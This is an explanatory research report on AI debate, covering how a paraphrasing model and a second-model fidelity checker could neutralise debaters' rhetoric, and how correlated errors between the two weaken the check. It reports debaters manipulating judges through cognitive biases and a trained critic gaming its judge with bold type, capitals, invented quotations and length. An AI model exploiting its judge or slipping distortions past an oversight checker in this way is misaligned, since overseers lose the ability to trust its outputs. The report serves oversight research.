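# Using a Second Language Model to Check Paraphrases in AI Debate, and the Risk That It Shares the Rewriter's Errors

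## What does a fidelity checker do in an AI debate?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two models argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original version as a zero-sum game. Both models see the question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one model answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska model objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali model replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports,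 since each debater has a reason to raise whatever hurts the other. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim.

Many researchers now think of debate as a training method in which the judge's verdict supplies the reward. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might argue that a research agent trained this way is honest enough to use. The evidence that debate helps judges is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, while weaker models gained little in most settings and sometimes got worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that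 debate seems to help a weak model judge only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Why paraphrase the arguments?

A judge responds to how an argument sounds as well as to what it claims. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors of judgement to cancel out during training. They worry instead about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions, because training will reward a debater for exploiting them.

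*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a Brown University experiment in which language models argued over which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known culprits. The experiment used four stories and 68 debates, four of which were unaltered baselines. In the other 64, the researchers regenerated one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known weakness in human judgement: a liking for length, a liking for jargon, a tendency to overlook logical fallacies, or anchoring, which is the tendency to be swayed by whatever information comes first. They did this equally often for the right side and the wrong side. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

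Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between a side's chance of winning when it manipulates and its chance when its opponent does, so the full difference is about 17 points. Estimates for individual techniques run from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none is statistically significant on its own. The pooled effect probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Only 30 per cent of participants could say which side was using a technique, and they were less likely to choose that side than those who could not (48 against 63 per cent).

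Liu and colleagues told their debaters to manipulate, but debaters can also learn to do so in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Compared with training without a critic, debate reduced reward hacking, which here means learning to please the judge instead of getting the answer right. But the critic began using bold type and emphatic language, and before a deliberately weakened judge it added block capitals and invented quotations. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict them. They capped critiques at up to 150 words, which also left the critic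 less room for nuance.

Paraphrasing would be another such restriction. A neutral rewrite removes capitals, jargon and padding but keeps the argument. The idea is inferred from how judges behave, and the groups that measured the problem propose other remedies. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists and scoring rubrics for judges. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes letting one debater overrule the human's answers on a small fraction of questions.

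Paraphrasing is also a partial remedy. Of the techniques in the Brown study, a rewriter could remove jargon by changing the vocabulary. The long versions contained an extra supporting reason, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep. Plain wording doesn't fix a false dilemma, and anchoring still works if the rewriter leaves the points in their original order. A paraphrase also keeps an invented quotation, so the opponent still has to expose it.

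The closest evidence on neutral rewriting comes from consumer complaints rather than debate. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite complaints in a plain, polite, chronological style before a model decided what remedy the customer should get. When GPT-4o-mini also made the decisions, the advantage of a college-educated writing style over a high-school one shrank by 94 per cent, and the decisions stayed about as sensitive to the facts as before. When a different model decided, two of the gaps between writing styles changed direction. The rewriting also did not make outcomes detectably more consistent across differently worded versions of the same complaint. Priest interprets a standardising rewrite as one more paraphrase. In a debate, a neutral rewrite would still reflect the rewriter's choice of words.

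### From argument to verdict

Suppose the question is whether a clinic should make a new drug its standard treatment for younger patients. The debater in favour writes, "The trial suggests the drug may reduce relapse in most patients under 40." The sentence then goes through four steps.

1. The rewriter, a language model, restates the argument in a neutral style. Priest's instruction would serve here: preserve every fact, claim and request, including its strength and certainty, and change only how the text is written.
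2. The fidelity checker, another language model, receives the original and the paraphrase side by side and compares their meaning.
3. If the checker accepts the paraphrase, it enters the transcript. If the checker rejects it, the system asks for a new paraphrase, calls in a person, or lets the original through.
4. The judge reads the paraphrased transcript and decides.

The rewriter might produce the sentence "The trial shows the drug reduces relapse in patients under 40." It is neutral, fluent and shorter than the original. The checker decides whether it should reach the judge.

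Some debate experiments already check mechanically what debaters tell the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a quotation counts as verified only if it matches the source article exactly, and the judge sees which quotations passed. Exact matching doesn't work for a paraphrase, because a paraphrase uses different words from the original. A language model has to compare the two instead, and the result depends on how that model interprets them.

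The choice of what to do after the checker rejects a paraphrase is important. If the judge then sees the original argument, a debater gains by writing prose that is hard to paraphrase. Letting the rewriter try again creates a different problem, because if it keeps producing faulty versions, the checker has more chances to accept one by mistake.

Rewriting can change which side appears to be winning without stating anything false. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) scored the support for a policy provision from the arguments for and against it. The provision scored 0.47 in the original debate, a slight net opposition. It scored 0.89, close to consensus, in a summary by one model, Haiku, because the summary kept three supporting arguments and only one opposing argument. Another model's summary gave 0.54. Paraphrasers, unlike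 summarisers, are not supposed to cut content, so the distortion in a debate pipeline should be smaller, but a rewriter that dropped some of one side's reasons would distort the debate in the same way.

### Meaning the same, in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts have the same meaning if each entails the other. A fidelity checker therefore tests whether the original entails the paraphrase and whether the paraphrase entails the original.

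A fidelity checker tests whether the original entails the paraphrase. If it doesn't, the paraphrase contains an addition, which is a claim the debater never made. For example, the rewriter might have written that the drug may reduce "relapse and hospital stays". The checker also tests whether the paraphrase entails the original, to detect omissions. A rewrite saying that the drug "may have some effect" in most patients under 40 follows from the original but omits the point about relapse. A paraphrase that contradicts the original fails both tests.

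Researchers who use models to check paraphrases ask for much the same thing. The evaluator prompt in *Rent-a-RAG* (2026), a study of text watermarking, has separate yes-or-no items for whether all facts in the paraphrase are present in the original and whether the paraphrase keeps the original's key facts. The prompt in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of paraphrased questions, calls for a single judgement on whether the rewrite adds or removes constraints.

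The drug-trial paraphrase makes three changes.

| | Original | Paraphrase | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence verb | suggests | shows | Tentative evidence becomes an established finding |
| Modal verb | may reduce | reduces | A possible effect becomes an actual one |
| Quantifier | most patients under 40 | patients under 40 | A stated majority becomes the group at large |

The original does not entail this stronger claim, so the test for additions should reject the paraphrase. The mistake is easy to make because the rewriter has mostly deleted words, including "may" and "most". But deleting a hedge adds to a claim by removing a limit on it. A checker that checks only that the same topics appear (a trial, a drug, relapse, patients under 40) will miss the change.

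The test for omissions is less useful here, because "shows" implies "suggests" and "reduces" implies "may reduce." It is less clear whether "most" follows. It does if "patients under 40" means all of them, but a reader could also take the phrase as describing the group's average, and a drug can lower the average by greatly helping a minority.

Any of the changes could alter the judge's verdict on the clinic's decision. If the opponent argues that one trial is too little evidence, "shows" makes the disputed point sound settled. With "reduces" in place of "may reduce", the judge weighs the drug's side effects against a certain benefit instead of a possible one. Dropping "most" matters if the opponent wants the clinic to test patients before treating them, since the argument for testing depends on some patients not responding. The changes can also hurt the debater who wrote the sentence, because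 a judge who knows that the trial was small may mark that debater down for overclaiming when the original was careful.

Requiring strict entailment in both directions would reject many usable paraphrases, because even a good one shifts some nuance, so a working checker has to tolerate some differences. In Priest's study, the evaluator models listed every factual difference and then rated whether it could reasonably change the remedy. To apply that standard in a debate, the checker would need to know the question in dispute. For example, swapping "suggests" and "shows" is harmless if both sides accept the trial and are arguing about the price.

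### How the check fails

A distortion is a change of meaning that the rewriter introduces. A miss is a distortion that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a faithful paraphrase that it rejects. A false alarm usually leads to a retry or takes up a few minutes of somebody's time. A miss is worse because nothing flags it. The judge can't compare the paraphrase with the original, and so rules on an argument that nobody made unless the debater it hurts is able to object. Debaters could also learn to exploit regular misses. If the pipeline reliably turned "suggests" into "shows", a debater could make a claim cautious enough to defend and let the rewriter strengthen it.

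The number of distortions a checker misses depends partly on how similar it is to the rewriter. Debate experiments often fill several roles with models from one family, meaning models from the same developer or built on the same base model. Carro and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, and Kenton and colleagues used Gemini models throughout. Choosing the rewriter and checker this way would risk correlated errors, meaning that both models err on the same items more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. For example, if both models treat "suggests" and "shows" as interchangeable, the rewriter can swap one for the other and the checker won't flag the change.

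*PTEB* (2025), a benchmark that paraphrases its own test sentences, used a Gemma model both to write the paraphrases and to rate them. Models from other families repeated the ratings and also judged the paraphrases close in meaning to the originals. That counts against Gemma simply favouring its own paraphrases, though the models may have agreed because they all overlooked the same errors.

### No direct test so far

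Literature searches found no published test of a rewriter and a fidelity checker working together in a debate. One may exist, but for now the evidence has to come from related tasks. Priest's complaints study has the most similar setup, with a rewriter that used a neutral style, a decision, and two evaluator models that compared the original with the rewrite. They compared them after the decisions were made, so the check never blocked a rewrite. At least one evaluator flagged a material change in 6.5 per cent of the neutral rewrites, but both did in only 0.2 per cent, so the count depends heavily on which model does the checking.

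Most of the other evidence comes from entailment judgements, summarisation and answer grading. Researchers can use these tasks to learn which changes models miss and how much their errors overlap, but the tasks seldom include an author who, like a debater, benefits when a distortion goes undetected.

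## Which changes of meaning do rewriters introduce, and do checkers notice them?

A distortion does the most harm when rewriters often make it and checkers often accept it. Researchers have measured how often each happens, but in separate experiments on different texts, so the results have to be compared one type of distortion at a time. The changes in these experiments fall into five types, each of which could occur in a rewrite of the drug-trial sentence from the previous section, "The trial suggests the drug may reduce relapse in most patients under 40."

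- A change of strength alters how firmly the writer commits to a claim. "Reduces" is stronger than "may reduce", and "might possibly reduce" is weaker.
- A change of scope alters how many cases the claim covers, as when "most patients under 40" becomes "patients".
- A reversal turns the claim into its opposite, for example by inserting "not" or by swapping the two sides of a comparison.
- A change of detail alters a number, name or date, or makes it less exact. "Under 40" might become "under about 40".
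- An omission or an addition may involve a whole reason or condition.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates strength from scope because evaluator models react to them differently. Most of the evidence on rewriters concerns strength.

### How rewriting changes certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They chose half of the radiology sentences because each contained a marker of uncertainty, such as "suggests". The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In further runs, the models rewrote the scientific findings as newspaper reports and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

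Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, then rated on a five-point scale whether the original or the rewrite stated the main finding with more certainty, without being told which was which. Belem and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts, and recorded a tie if the two answers picked different texts. They counted both slight and clear differences as distortion.

By this measure, the models changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64.0 per cent of the scientific findings they paraphrased, and of 24.3 to 38.3 per cent of the radiology sentences. For example, one report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3 stated it as the explanation. Newspaper style raised the figure to as much as 75.3 per cent. Human writers changed the certainty in 23.9 per cent of their news sentences about the same findings, though they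 had other aims and often more context.

Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences, but Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the radiology sentences. Tentative sentences were most at risk. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain scientific sentences, while the models lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 per cent of the most certain ones.

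Larger models did not reliably do better, and they did not all err in the same direction. The table covers the largest model that Belem and colleagues tried from each of three developers. The "lowered" figures are the total minus the increases.

| Model | Science rewritten as news: raised / lowered (%) | Radiology paraphrase: raised / lowered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 / 31.0 | 16.2 / 2.8 |
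| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 / 24.0 | 17.4 / 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 / 19.6 | 15.5 / 3.1 |

Rewriters tend to overstate when paraphrasing radiology text, but in news writing GPT-5.4 weakens findings twice as often as it strengthens them, and Gemini does the reverse.

These percentages should be read with caution. When 129 people made the same comparisons on a sample of 240 pairs, their agreement was low (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4-mini tracked the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did, but it counted many shifts that a good number of readers would not see. Priest's evaluators, looking for material changes, flagged far fewer rewrites.

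The GPT models had some of the lowest distortion rates, but a GPT model measured them. If that model misses the kinds of change its own family makes, GPT rewriters will look more faithful than they are. Belem and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with an older type of classifier, which ranked the GPT models in the same order. This gives some support to the ranking within the GPT family, but it doesn't show how GPT compares with Claude and Gemini.

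Better instructions reduce distortion but don't eliminate it. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompt: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the certainty of the original. Averaged over the five models, distortion in scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent. The models had previously raised certainty more often than they lowered it. With the instruction about certainty, they did both about equally often, but they still raised it in 19.4 per cent of paraphrases. These errors may cancel out on average over thousands of rewrites, but a judge who reads a single debate can still be misled if the rewriter strengthens one side's main claim and weakens the other's.

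Turning off the randomness in a model's choice of words, which many developers do to make its output repeatable, raised distortion by 9 to 20 per cent, mostly through extra overstatement. Repeated rewriting also increased distortion in the radiology sentences: Claude Haiku, working each time from its own last version, had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of them after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. A debate system runs the same risk if it sends a rejected paraphrase back for revision instead of starting again from the debater's original.

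More encouragingly, Belem and colleagues asked the models what they believed about each scientific finding and found no meaningful link between those beliefs and the direction of distortion. This matters because a rewriter that strengthened the claims it agreed with would favour one debater. However, the study used published findings rather than the contested claims that debates are about.

### When a rewriter is too careful

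Instructions can also push a rewriter towards understatement. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to rewrite claims from scientific papers in five ways: to fix the grammar, improve the flow, suit an academic conference, impress reviewers, or sound more cautious. Every prompt included an instruction not to alter the factual content.

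One original sentence gave the percentages of a study's participants who had finished primary school, who drank alcohol and who smoked. The cautious rewrite added "approximately", "about" and "roughly" before the three figures, while the other four rewrites left them exact. Wu and colleagues describe changing "30%" to "roughly 30%" as a common failure. They searched for hedges just before a number, a unit or a comparison, and found new ones in 26.3 per cent of the cautious rewrites and in fewer than 10 per cent of the rewrites from each of the other four prompts.

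A vaguer number is harder to refute. Suppose a debater says "30%" when the true figure is 28%. If the rewriter changes this to "roughly 30%", the claim becomes arguably right, and an opponent who had caught the mistake can no longer point to it as clearly. The risk depends on how a designer words the request for neutral style, since asking for "measured" or "restrained" prose is close to what the cautious prompts asked for.

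When asked to impress reviewers, the same rewriter strengthened claims. For example, it changed a statement that fine-tuning "led to a decline" in a model's writing scores to say that the scores "markedly decline". Wu and colleagues then had eleven models decide whether a table or figure supported each claim. After cautious rewriting, all eleven became more likely to say that the evidence supported the claim, by about 2 to 9 percentage points, whether or not it did. Accuracy mostly held steady because the models usually leaned strongly toward one answer, but the same shift might have changed their answers on closer questions.

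Four members of the research team also checked 282 of the rewritten claims by hand. They found that the meaning had survived in 81.8 per cent of their judgements. The rate was lowest, at 74.5 per cent, for the rewrites meant to impress reviewers. But the strictest checker reported a change in 32.7 per cent of cases and the most lenient in 4.7 per cent.

Their written guidelines show why this is difficult. Annotators had to ask whether any possible evidence would support one version and not the other. "Approximately 20% better" differs from "20% better" by that test, but the guidelines class a switch from "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as only a change of tone. Belem and colleagues' method would probably record that switch as a drop in certainty. A checker using one definition would therefore reject paraphrases that a checker using the other would accept.

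### Longer arguments

A debater's turn is usually longer than one sentence, so a rewriter can merge points, reorder them, or leave some out.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and then revised after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general improvement to minimal edits or grammar corrections only. They then converted every draft and revision into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and compared how far and in which direction each revision moved the essay's embedding.

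The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. GPT-5-mini changed the essays most and Claude Haiku least, but all three models shared this direction. The shift was smaller but still present when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so a shared shift towards formal prose would produce some of this pattern even if the rewrites kept every claim. The individual edits are better evidence that meaning changed. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps America is not ready". Given the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku wrote that the *drawbacks* do not outweigh the *benefits*, which reverses the comparison. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the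 country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. In another essay, GPT-5-mini, which was allowed to make general improvements, replaced a list of four objections to the technology with a remark that it is imperfect.

Abdulhai and colleagues chose such cases as illustrations and do not count how often a conclusion changed. The expert's comments may also have called for changes of content, which a debate rewriter's instructions would forbid. Still, the grammar edit shows that a model can reverse a conclusion even when its instructions allow only small corrections.

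Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, reached a more favourable conclusion, that the models they tested focus an argument without changing what it means. They asked Llama 3.1 and three smaller models to improve arguments from several collections, including the same self-driving essays, and scored the results on 57 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and persuasiveness. The models usually shortened the texts, used longer words and moved the tone closer to neutral. In a blind comparison, readers preferred the new version 79 per cent of the time.

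The study's figures leave room for doubt about its conclusion on meaning, which rests on measures such as sentiment and on a close reading of ten texts per collection. In the self-driving collection, the number of sentences that served as premises (reasons offered for a claim) fell by about five to nine per essay. Much of this drop is probably due to merging. Llama 3.1 combined sentences about six to eight times per essay and deleted fewer than one sentence, and the software that counted premises gave each sentence a single label, so it counted two reasons in one sentence as one. But nobody traced each reason from the original to the rewrite. The close reading also found that Llama 3.1 sometimes invented additional references where an author had cited some.

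Merging sentences can change their meaning even when the rewrite keeps every reason. Suppose a debater writes, "The trial was small. Relapse fell by a third." A rewriter might produce "Although the trial was small, relapse fell by a third", which keeps both facts but implies that the judge should give less weight to the trial's size.

Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts, using 500 academic abstracts. Of the claims they could match between original and output, 15 to 25 per cent changed in certainty, a smaller share than in the single-sentence test. Increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, a greater imbalance than in the single-sentence test. Some of these outputs were summaries, and the researchers had not validated this version of their measure against human readers. If each claim in a five-claim argument had a 15 per cent chance of shifting, independently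 of the others, the argument would have a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one shift.

Rewriters from different developers therefore tend to make some of the same changes, such as using formal wording and stating tentative findings more firmly, although GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 are exceptions on certainty in particular tasks. These averages do not establish that two models distort the same sentences, a question covered in the later section on correlated errors.

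### What evaluator models notice

Chen and colleagues tested whether checkers notice changes of meaning by asking seven evaluator models to judge whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers made small edits that caused claims to overreach, either by widening their scope or by making them stronger. As controls, they changed only the formatting, the level of formality or the order of clauses.

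A model that changed its verdict after every edit would catch every overreaching claim, but it would be useless because it would also react to surface edits. Chen and colleagues therefore collected graded scores and set each model's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90 per cent of the surface edits. They then counted how often the verdict changed after an edit that mattered. Three people had labelled the edits beforehand, and the test included only edits that at least two of them agreed had the intended effect.

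| Edit to the claim | Type | Evaluators changed their verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | Scope | 44.5 |
| Extension to another domain | Scope | 44.5 |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9 |
| One observation restated as a general property | Scope | 35.8 |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9 |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 23.5 |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 21.0 |
| Clauses reordered | Surface | 8.4 |
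| More or less formal wording | Surface | 5.3 |
| Formatting changed | Surface | 2.9 |

The evaluators reacted to a missing hedge about a fifth of the time, less than half as often as to a stronger quantifier. The size of the edit doesn't explain this, because removing a hedge changed sentence length slightly more than strengthening a quantifier did. All seven models were more responsive to changes of scope than to changes of strength, although for one of them the difference was negligible. But the evaluators caught removed conditions, which count as changes of strength, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit.

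The models vary widely around these averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 56.1 per cent of the edits that mattered, and Llama 4 Scout after 9.3 per cent. Most of the seven models are small and inexpensive, and a developer's strongest model might do considerably better.

The task also differs from a fidelity checker's comparison of two meanings. Chen and colleagues asked about overreach, so an evaluator could notice a missing hedge and still judge that the evidence supported the bolder claim. Belem and colleagues' evaluator, which had to identify the more certain of two texts, matched the average human opinion reasonably well. This hints that models can detect a change in a claim's strength when prompted to look for it. A prompt to check only whether the meaning has survived does not mention strength.

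Models can also change a claim by adding what looks like filler. For their controls, Chen and colleagues wanted padding that lengthened a sentence without changing its claim, but the model kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert that the claim is familiar or established. Human annotators found a change of meaning in 67.4 per cent of the padded sentences in the first batch. Three revisions of the prompt did not fix the problem, but an automatic search for a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 10.9 per cent. A debate system could run a similar search for added or missing hedges before consulting a second model.

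### Reversals, names and small words

Chen and colleagues' list does not include negation. The best evidence on it comes from *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026). They copied Wikipedia passages of one to nineteen sentences and changed one sentence in each copy by inserting "not", replacing a named entity, or swapping "and" with "or". Seven models then scored the similarity of each original and its altered copy from 0 to 100.

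Every model gave its lowest average scores to the negated sentences and its highest to the swaps of "and" and "or", with changed names in between. For single-sentence passages, the negated versions scored from 18 with GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4 to 52 with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. A checker comparing one sentence at a time should therefore catch an added "not". But every negation tested used that word, so the result may not apply to reversals like the one in the self-driving essay, which swapped the nouns without adding or removing a negation.

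A negated sentence lowers the score less in longer passages. With one negated sentence among 15 to 19, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 per cent of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o did so for 16 per cent. A checker that used Sol and accepted scores of 90 or above would miss nearly all of these contradictions.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Sol overlooked them, because the other sentences were identical and the scoring instructions gave credit for shared subject matter. Gemma, under a different scoring guide, also seems to have noticed many of the "and"/"or" swaps and judged them trivial. It put 75 per cent of the swaps in the band reserved for completely equivalent texts, most often at a score of 98, though it nearly always gave identical texts 100. Yet such a swap would change the answer in a debate about whether a treatment requires both of two conditions or only one.

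Scores also depended on where the change appeared and what surrounded it. GPT-4o and Gemma penalized alterations in the first half of a passage up to 5 or 6 points more than those in the second half, so they might penalize a changed caveat less if it comes at the end of an argument. Most models penalized a change less when the surrounding sentences were unrelated to the altered one, presumably because nothing nearby contradicted it.

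Aksoy and colleagues tested one way of comparing texts claim by claim, which should avoid the dilution. They had Gemma extract the facts from each text as short subject-relation-object statements, which a program then matched exactly. Because Gemma worded the facts differently on each pass, a passage compared with itself scored only 58 on average, and altered pairs outscored identical ones of the same length 37 to 41 per cent of the time. A checker that worked this way would often raise false alarms. Looser matching might help, but it would let some real changes through.

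### Where common distortions meet weak detection

The table sets the two sets of findings next to each other. "Not measured" refers to these six studies.

| Change | Rewriters | Evaluator models | Shared blind spot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge removed | Common: 19.4% of science paraphrases gained certainty despite instructions to preserve it | Verdict changed in 21.0% of cases | Strongest candidate |
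| Intensifier added | Seen when the prompt asks for persuasion; no count | Verdict changed in 23.5% of cases | Plausible |
| Hedge added | Common in some settings: GPT-5.4 weakened 31.0% of findings in news rewriting | Not measured | Unknown |
| Number made vaguer | Hedges before numbers or comparisons in 26.3% of cautious rewrites, under 10% with other prompts | Not measured | Unknown |
| Scope widened | Not measured | Verdict changed in 29.9 to 44.5% of cases, depending on the edit | Unknown |
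| Condition dropped | Not measured | Verdict changed in 37.9% of cases | Unknown |
| Claim reversed | Isolated example | Low scores in single sentences, often high ones in long passages | Possible in long texts |
| Reason dropped | Fewer premise sentences, at least partly through merging | Not measured | Unknown |

Removed hedges are the only change with substantial evidence about both rewriters and checkers. The evidence doesn't match exactly, because Belem and colleagues counted every rise in certainty, including those caused by a stronger verb rather than a deleted "may". Still, models often make claims firmer when asked to preserve meaning, and they often fail to react to a removed hedge when asked to evaluate a claim.

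If a rewriter raised the certainty of 19.4 per cent of paraphrases and a checker missed 79 per cent of those changes, about 15 in 100 paraphrases would reach the judge with more certainty than the debater had expressed. This estimate is rough because it combines rates from different tasks and models, and it assumes that the checker is no more likely to miss the rewriter's own changes than the ones Chen and colleagues planted.

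Added hedges may be a problem of similar size, and almost nothing is known about whether checkers notice them. In Chen and colleagues' test, every edit that should have changed the verdict made a claim bolder or broader. Understatement also tends to look harmless, so a checker looking for invented or exaggerated claims may not flag a change from "reduces" to "may reduce", even though it removes part of the debater's argument. The test for omissions should catch this change.

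The most serious gap in the evidence for debate concerns dropped reasons, because a judge weighs reasons and cannot notice that one is missing if it never saw it. None of these studies counted individual lost reasons or deliberately removed one to test whether an evaluator would notice.

### The drug-trial sentence again

The paraphrase was "The trial shows the drug reduces relapse in patients under 40." The words "shows" and "reduces" both change the strength of the claim. Rewriters often make this kind of change, and it is the kind evaluators most often fail to flag. The paraphrase also drops "most", which widens the claim's scope, a kind of change that evaluators notice more readily.

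At Chen and colleagues' average rates, an evaluator would react to each change of strength 21 per cent of the time and to the missing "most" 44.5 per cent of the time. If its reactions were independent, it would react to at least one of the three changes in about 65 per cent of cases. That figure is optimistic, because a model that misses one hedge probably misses the next. If it caught the hedges only when it also caught the missing "most", the figure would drop to 44.5 per cent. Even that may be too high, because "patients under 40" is vaguer than an explicit "all patients under 40".

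Rejecting a paraphrase doesn't guarantee that all its errors get fixed either. Suppose the checker objects only to the missing "most". The rewriter restores the word and submits "The trial shows the drug reduces relapse in most patients under 40." This corrects the one fault the checker was likely to notice, but the judge still reads a tentative result as an established one.

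## How much protection is lost when rewriter and checker share errors?

The estimate that about 15 in 100 paraphrases would reach the judge with added certainty assumed that a checker misses the rewriter's own changes no more often than it misses changes planted by researchers. That assumption fails if the checker shares the rewriter's blind spots. How much protection is lost depends on how often the two models make errors on the same paraphrases. Software engineers worked out how to calculate this kind of loss in the 1980s, when they wanted to know how well a second program could protect against faults in the first.

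### An example with 1,000 sentences

Suppose debaters write 1,000 sentences, of which 900 are plain statements and 100 contain a hedge such as "may" or "suggests". Suppose also that the rewriter distorts hedged sentences far more often than plain ones, and that the checker is much worse at catching distortions in them. These assumptions follow the evidence on removed hedges in the previous section, but the rates in this example are illustrative, not measured.

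| | Plain | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rewriter distorts | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Distortions | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Checker misses | 5% | 60% | 39% |
| Distortions that reach the judge | 0.9 | 18 | 18.9 |

Suppose a developer tests the checker by planting one error in each of 1,000 sentences, of which 900 are plain and 100 are hedged. The checker misses 45 of the errors in plain sentences and 60 of those in hedged ones, an overall miss rate of 10.5 per cent. The developer knows that the rewriter produces 48 distortions per 1,000 sentences and so expects the checker to miss about 5. It misses about 19, because 30 of the 48 are in hedged sentences, where the checker is weakest. The useful number is the checker's miss rate on the distortions this rewriter makes, which is 39 per cent.

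If the checker's misses had been unrelated to the rewriter's distortions, it would have stopped 43 of the 48 distortions. It stops 29, so about a third of the expected protection is lost. The judge reads only what the checker accepts, and therefore sees 19 distortions instead of 5, nearly four times as many as the test predicted. The check helps least with hedged sentences. Before it, 30 in 100 hedged paraphrases contain a distortion. Assuming no false alarms, the checker accepts 88 of the 100, and 18 of those, about a fifth, still contain one.

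The miss rate also changes with the text. If 300 of the 1,000 sentences were hedged, as might happen in a debate about medical evidence, the same rewriter would produce 104 distortions and the same checker would miss 55 of them, or 53 per cent. A developer therefore can't measure the miss rate on one kind of debate and assume that it holds for another.

### The general result

The software engineers were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and the system compares or combines their outputs. A rewriter and checker are most like a reactor protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The protection system fails only if both channels fail on the same event, just as a distortion reaches the judge only if the rewriter makes it and the checker accepts it.

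Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided the basic model, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain in terms of difficulty. The difficulty of an input, θ(x), is the probability that a program picked at random from all those that programmers might write will fail on input x. Two programs written separately fail independently on any particular input, so the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². But the system has to handle a whole range of inputs, and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average:

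P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too. Their failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice programs produced in the same way will share failures even if the programmers never communicate. In a made-up example with five possible inputs, Littlewood and colleagues give a single program a failure rate of 0.58 per cent. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 0.0034 per cent of the time. In the example they fail together 0.37 per cent of the time, about 110 times as often.

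Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs produced by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of the two difficulties

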